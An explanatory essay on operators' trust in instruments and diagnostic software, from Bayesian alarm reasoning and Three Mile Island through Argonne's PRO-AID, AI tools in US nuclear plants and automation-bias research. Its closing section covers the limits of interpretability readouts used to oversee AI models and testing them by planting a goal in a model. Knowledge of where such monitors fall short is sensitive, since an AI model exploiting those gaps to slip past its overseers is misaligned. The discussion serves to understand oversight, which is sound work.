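A warning system that is right on 99.9 percent of quiet nights can still give mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. If about 1,000 nights in a billion have a real attack, and all of these set off the alarm, there will also be about a million false alarms on the other nights, so only about one alarm in a thousand will be real.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. In September 1983 the Soviet Union had just shot down a Korean airliner, and relations with the United States were very bad. If the chance of an attack that night was one in a thousand, the same alarm raises it to about 50 percent, close to Petrov's own estimate. Further evidence can change it again. Suppose half of all false alarms show only a handful of missiles, but only one real attack in a hundred would start that way. Seeing just five missiles then reduces the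 chance from 50 percent to about 2 percent.

Bayes' rule can't help if the evidence is false. Someone on the *Vincennes* who expected an attack and heard the false report that the aircraft was descending could reason correctly and still conclude that it was hostile.

The probability that an alarm is real doesn't by itself determine how to respond, because that also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A 0.1 percent chance of a nuclear attack justifies further checking but not launching missiles. Shutting down a reactor does relatively little harm, so even a small chance that an alarm is real may justify it. Operators with good reason to doubt an alarm may therefore still have no good reason to block the automatic response.

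The same reasoning can justify acting against a reassuring reading. Relief valves like the one at Three Mile Island had stuck open about 2 percent of the time. The light indicating that the valve was closed would look the same whether or not it had stuck, so it shouldn't have changed that figure, but the falling pressure should have. Suppose that pressure always keeps falling when a valve sticks open, and does so one time in 20 when the valve has closed properly. The chance that the valve was open then rises from 2 percent to about 29 percent:

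0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.29

An operator who made this calculation would still have thought the valve was probably closed. But closing the block valve was easy and could stop a serious leak, so a 29 percent chance that the valve was open was more than enough reason to do it. Operators can therefore sensibly overrule a reading without being sure that it is wrong.

Operators need a rough idea of how often the equipment fails and what its indicators actually measure. Nobody had given the crew at Three Mile Island that information in a form they could use. Failure rates measured in normal operation can be badly wrong in an accident, when heat may have damaged several gauges at once. An operator who uses the normal rates will then trust the gauges too much, however carefully they reason.

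## Whether software and AI between sensor and operator change the problem

Software can compare dozens of readings every second and apply what engineers know about how each instrument fails. An operator can't do this in the first minutes of an accident, so software might provide the check on the instruments that sceptics say operators lack. But the operator then depends on the software as well as the sensors, and may see only the software's conclusion.

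### From a raw signal to a recommended action

Gauges have long involved some computation. The pressure instruments at Fukushima, for example, subtracted a fixed 90 or 97 kPa before anyone saw a reading. Newer software adds more steps. Suppose a tank has three level gauges, each sending 4 milliamps when the tank is empty and 20 when the water is 10 m deep.

1. Raw signal: The gauges send 10.4, 10.5 and 13.6 milliamps, which stand for 4.00, 4.06 and 6.00 m. An operator can compare the three, or have a technician measure the currents behind the panel.
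2. Validated signal: The software drops the reading that disagrees and displays the average of the other two, 4.03 m. The operator can check this step only if the screen still shows the 6.00 m. If heat has damaged two gauges in the same way, 6.00 m may be the true level.
3. Estimated state: The displayed level is falling by 6 mm a minute and the tank has an area of 2 m², so the software calculates that the tank is losing 12 litres a minute. An operator who knows the area can repeat the sum, but it is only as good as the level.
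4. Diagnosis: Flow meters show as much water going in as coming out, so the software reports a leak, with a probability of 80 percent. The operator can ask what else a leak would cause, and send someone to look for water on the floor, but can't easily check the 80 percent.
5. Recommended action: The software advises closing a valve. The operator can still consider how much harm this would do if the diagnosis is wrong.

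Each processing step between sensor and operator saves the operator work but removes some evidence. An operator who sees only the advice to close a valve doesn't know that one gauge reading differed from the others by 2 m. The software could keep the earlier steps on the screen, though in an emergency the operator may not have time to look at them.

A computed diagnosis is in some ways like a gauge reading. By Lewis's test for sight, either is informative if it would have been different had the plant been in a different state. But a diagnosis depends on many sensors and on a model of the plant, so it can go wrong in more ways. It also leaves the operator with fewer independent readings to check it against. If the software has already used the pressure, temperature and flow to reach its diagnosis, their agreement with the diagnosis is weak evidence that they are all correct.

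Software that displays a diagnosis has already interpreted the instrument readings, whereas operators must interpret a gauge themselves. At Three Mile Island, the level gauge was probably accurate, but the operators wrongly inferred from it that the loop was too full. Software written by people who would have made the same inference could have displayed "loop too full". An operator who disagreed would then have had to go against the plant's computer as well as their own training.

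### How PRO-AID finds a faulty sensor

PRO-AID, a diagnosis system from Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, looks for faults using the readings a plant already has. Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) explain in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* that it uses equations the readings must satisfy if nothing is wrong. If the difference between the two sides of an equation, called the residual, is larger than noise can explain, either a sensor or a piece of equipment is faulty.

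Take a heat exchanger in which a hot stream of liquid warms an equal flow of cooler liquid. The hot stream enters at 300 °C and leaves at 200 °C, while the cooler one enters at 150 °C and leaves at 250 °C. If no heat escapes, the hot stream should lose as much as the other gains:

(300 − 200) − (250 − 150) = 0

Now suppose that the thermometer at the hot outlet starts to read 10 degrees too high:

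(300 − 210) − (250 − 150) = −10

The residual shows that there is a fault but not where it is. A hot inlet thermometer reading 10 degrees too low would also give −10, and so would an error in either of the other two thermometers. PRO-AID therefore needs several equations that use different sensors. Where a sensor is missing, it calculates the value from the physics of the rest of the system. Dave and colleagues call this a virtual sensor.

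They tested this on a heat exchanger at an Argonne facility that circulates liquid sodium. Staff added 10 °C to the output of one thermocouple, an electrical thermometer. About a minute later, five residuals moved away from zero. The equations for all five used the altered thermocouple, and none of the other three thermocouples appeared in all five. Together with the residuals that stayed at zero, this pattern matched only the fault that staff had introduced.

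Sceptics say an operator can't make this kind of check. The altered reading was plausible and no duplicate gauge contradicted it, but the software still detected the alteration. An operator could in principle do the same arithmetic, but not every second for a whole plant.

The minute's delay comes from having to distinguish a fault from ordinary noise. If the noise in successive readings is independent, the time needed is inversely proportional to the square of the error. An error of 1 °C would then take about 100 times as long to find as one of 10 °C, or more than an hour and a half. Engineers could lower the threshold to find it sooner, but this would cause more false alarms.

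A virtual sensor's value is calculated from other sensors' readings, so it is only as reliable as they are. O'Hara and colleagues illustrated this weakness with their water tank example, where a calculated inflow made a drifting level gauge look correct. Argonne National Laboratory describes a partial remedy. When PRO-AID diagnoses a sensor failure, it stops using that sensor and works out a new set of virtual ones. But each lost sensor leaves fewer equations for detecting the next fault, and heat or a power failure may disable many sensors at once.

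PRO-AID also needs a correct model. If its model of Three Mile Island had assumed, as the operators did, that the loop was full of liquid, the rising level and falling pressure would have produced large residuals, a clearer warning than the crew got from the panel. But the software might have reported the accurate level gauge as faulty, because the model did not allow for steam in the loop.

Argonne has also applied PRO-AID to data from two American nuclear utilities and used it in studies with plant operators in a full-scope simulator. Argonne reports that the system correctly diagnosed faulty sensors and other problems. These results are promising, but the sodium test involved one planted error in a small system that was otherwise working normally.

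*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an easier test, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o helped start up a test rig. The model flagged inconsistent readings, such as negative flow rates. An operator can often reject such a reading without help, as with the tank level that read 9 percent below empty. Software is more useful for finding a false reading that looks normal, like the one from Argonne's thermocouple.

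### When nobody can follow the computation

Every step in PRO-AID's equations is ordinary physics, so an engineer with enough time can follow it. This isn't true of large neural networks, which learn their own internal rules from data. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process "essentially epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if that person's nature makes it impossible to know everything about the process that bears on whether to believe its result.

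Humphreys thought that computational science could "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise". People design a neural network, but training determines how it represents the world. One feature may be spread over many units, and each unit may help to represent many features. Scientists may have no concept that matches what the network represents.

Ratti (2026) argues in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* that this is too pessimistic, and adapts the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control to science. A method meets the tracking condition if it responds to the standards that scientists in the field accept, and the tracing condition if at least one of them can use those standards to explain how it reached its result. Control comes in degrees, and scientists can have good control of a method and still find that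 it gives bad results.

Ratti's main reply to Humphreys is that opacity matters for some purposes and not others. In cancer research, biologists can't learn the mechanism behind a cancer from a network that sorts tumours into types. But if they only want the tumours sorted, they can compare the network's types with clinical and laboratory measurements. Ratti adds that people choose the problem, the data and the measure of success. They decide, for example, whether missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm.

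Much of this carries over to engineers who build a diagnosis system for a reactor. They can test it on thousands of simulated faults without understanding its internal rules, and decide how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer leaks. The argument is much weaker for an operator with ten minutes to act. A biologist can wait for a laboratory result that the network did not use, but an operator's other evidence is mostly the readings that the software has already used, unless a field operator can go and look.

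Humphreys's definition of opacity is useful here because it refers to a particular person and time. A program that an engineer could trace in a week isn't essentially opaque, since more time would solve the problem. But for an operator who has only ten minutes, the effect is much the same as if it were.

Ratti also concedes that scientists' control is only partial, because a tool can change their goals. Biologists who use machine learning may drift away from explaining mechanisms and towards prediction, which machine learning does well. In a control room, a system trained on a fixed list of faults could similarly draw a crew's attention to faults on the list. Before 1979, a leak from the top of the pressurizer would probably have been missing from such a list, or listed with the wrong symptoms.

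Some researchers are trying to make the networks less opaque. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, Lee (2025) trained a small language model further on material about a boiling-water reactor, then studied how the network encodes and uses that knowledge. Such work could help engineers decide whether to install a model of this kind. It is unlikely to help an operator during a fault, because the operator would have to interpret the network as well as the plant.

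### Document search, diagnosis and control

Most of the AI that American nuclear plants had adopted by late 2026 searches documents and has no connection to a plant's instruments. In August 2026, the start-up Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, EPRI and the Nuclear Energy Institute. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes NIVA's two tools, one that answers questions using regulations, standards and technical reports, and one that finds accounts of earlier incidents at other plants. The search software learned the industry's vocabulary from more than 53 million pages of NRC documents.

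Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes *IEEE Spectrum* as reporting that nearly all of the 94 American reactors had been offered AI tools that year, and that most had accepted. But NIVA and its competitor Nuclearn "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". Users can catch such a tool's mistakes fairly easily by opening the document it cites.

A tool that finds old incidents could help with one of the failures behind the Three Mile Island accident, which was that the crew never learned what had happened at Davis-Besse. But it might have found both Kelly's memo about the injection and Walters's mistaken reply, leaving the user to decide which was right. It would also have been more useful to the people who wrote the training than to a crew with a hundred alarms sounding.

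NIVA's developers plan to bring it closer to diagnosing plant problems. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a set of slides that EPRI presented to the NRC in March, lists a troubleshooting tool, scheduled for the second quarter of 2026, that would offer "AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions". In August the tool was still in development, with a trial planned for later in the year. If such a tool's only information about the plant is what its user types, it can't correct a user who has misread the plant. For example, a crew that mistakenly described its problem as an overfull pressurizer might get a well-sourced plan for the wrong fault.

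Other software carries out procedures. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025) mapped the name and position of every button on the screens of a simulated Chinese gas-cooled reactor in *AutoGraph*. Their program matches each written step to a button, works out which screens to open, and clicks. In a test with six graduate students and five tasks of four to seven steps each, they report that it considerably shortened the work. The program could prevent slips such as pressing the wrong button, but carrying out a step correctly doesn't show that the step was right for the plant's actual state. The operators at Three Mile Island pressed the buttons they intended to press, but they had misjudged the state of the plant.

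AI that adjusts a reactor directly is much rarer. Examples include the Purdue tests and a project by Microsoft and the US Department of Energy. *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026) describes the project as using AI to automate reactor control.

Researchers are also building instruments that measure the operators. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) estimates operators' "situation awareness", meaning how well they perceive and understand what is happening and foresee what comes next. It uses 212 incident reports from Chinese plants to work out how 11 factors, such as training and stress, affect one another. A neural network trained to predict awareness scores had an average error of 13.8 percent.

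The scores came from a questionnaire in which operators rate their own awareness, so the network predicts how aware people think they are. The operators who cut the injection at Davis-Besse agreed with each other and thought they were right, so they might have rated themselves highly. Chen and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference between predicted and actual ratings and took this as a sign that the two agree, but a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. A supervisor could use such an estimate to notice that a crew is overloaded, but not that the crew has misunderstood the plant.

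### Do people follow wrong advice?

Diagnosis software helps most if operators accept its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment on this in 1999, and *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, gives the details. Eighty students did a simple flight-simulator task in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and responded to 100 events. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do.

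The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, or 41 percent, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3 percent. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them, or 65 percent. They had correct gauges in front of them, and the experimenters had told them that the gauges, unlike the aid, were always right.

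On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. Evidently, knowing that a computer makes mistakes is not enough to make people check it.

The aid still helped overall. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without. On the 88 events where the aid was right, they responded correctly to 83, against 72 for those without. An average like this can be a poor guide for a nuclear plant, where one wrong diagnosis during an accident may matter more than hundreds of right ones during normal operation.

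In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found that working in pairs didn't reduce either kind of error, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. Teaching people about both kinds reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but it didn't help them notice events that the aid had missed.

Students have little at stake, but professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of a fire. Afterwards the pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

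More recent research suggests that automation bias depends heavily on the people and the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they knew little about, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks similar to their real work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias.

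Experts still make such errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from medical software made a wrong judgement 26 percent more likely. Doctors who would misjudge 20 cases in 100 by themselves would therefore misjudge about 25 with wrong advice. The study also cites a finding that less experienced doctors changed their diagnoses more readily when software disagreed. Time pressure is the main difference between an operator in an accident and a doctor reading a slide, but the evidence on its effect is mixed.

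Newer experiments can also measure automation bias more precisely. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US Military Academy and the general public first made an identification on their own, then saw an AI's recommendation. The researchers counted automation bias only when someone switched to a wrong recommendation. This separates people whom the AI misled from people who would have been wrong anyway. The method doesn't capture events that people miss because software gave no alert, as happened with Skitka's students.

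The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. Checking a computer in a nuclear plant can mean finding a gauge on another panel or sending someone across the site, so the effect of extra work is more worrying for operators than the students' errors in the 1990s.

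Reactor operators are probably less credulous than Skitka's students, since field studies show that they routinely question their instruments. But they learned to do this with gauges they had seen fail. If a new diagnosis system is right for several years, they will get little practice in catching its errors.

### Do explanations help?

Developers often hope to solve this problem by having the software explain its recommendations. *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that accurate explanations may help establish trust and make an operator more likely to follow an AI's recommendation. More trust is useful when the recommendation is right but harmful when it is wrong, so a good experiment has to measure whether explanations help people reject bad advice as well as accept good advice. Dutta and colleagues note that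 the effects of explanations on performance, trust and workload are not fully understood.

Lewis's test suggests that an explanation helps an operator catch a wrong diagnosis only if the error would change the explanation in a way the operator can notice. A language model can write an equally fluent explanation whether the diagnosis is right or wrong.

PRO-AID provides examples of both kinds of explanation. Dave and colleagues connected it to GPT-4 so that operators could ask about a diagnosis in ordinary language. Language models sometimes present made-up information as fact, so separate software selects the information GPT-4 receives. When asked about the altered thermocouple, the system listed the five residuals that had moved and the sensors each one depends on. An operator can check the reasoning by looking at those sensors and considering whether the fault would produce that pattern,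 but this can't reveal an error in the plant model underlying the equations.

GPT-4's comments on individual sensors are harder to use. It correctly identified the faulty thermocouple, citing a sudden increase in both the average reading and the variation between readings. It also correctly concluded that a healthy one was working normally, but described a steady rise in both measures and said the readings were "becoming less consistent over time". An operator would struggle to see how those reasons supported the conclusion, and might accept it only because it sounded expert.

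The experiment with 2,784 people suggests that explanations should also make checking easier. An operator can check a list of five sensors and their current readings in seconds, whereas three paragraphs of prose add to the operator's work. The most useful line may be a pointer to what the operator should look at if the diagnosis is wrong, such as a gauge that the software didn't use.

### Readouts of AI models

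People who supervise AI models also depend on computed readouts, because nobody can see directly what a model is calculating. One example is Lee's analysis of how a language model encodes what it has learned about a reactor. Such an analysis is harder to check than a reactor's pressure gauge. Technicians can test the gauge against a known pressure, but nobody has an independent measurement of what a model is "thinking" to compare the analysis with. Researchers can plant a known fact or goal in a model and see whether the analysis finds it, much as Argonne's staff planted a 10 °C error. As with PRO-AID, success would show that the method can find what its testers thought to plant.
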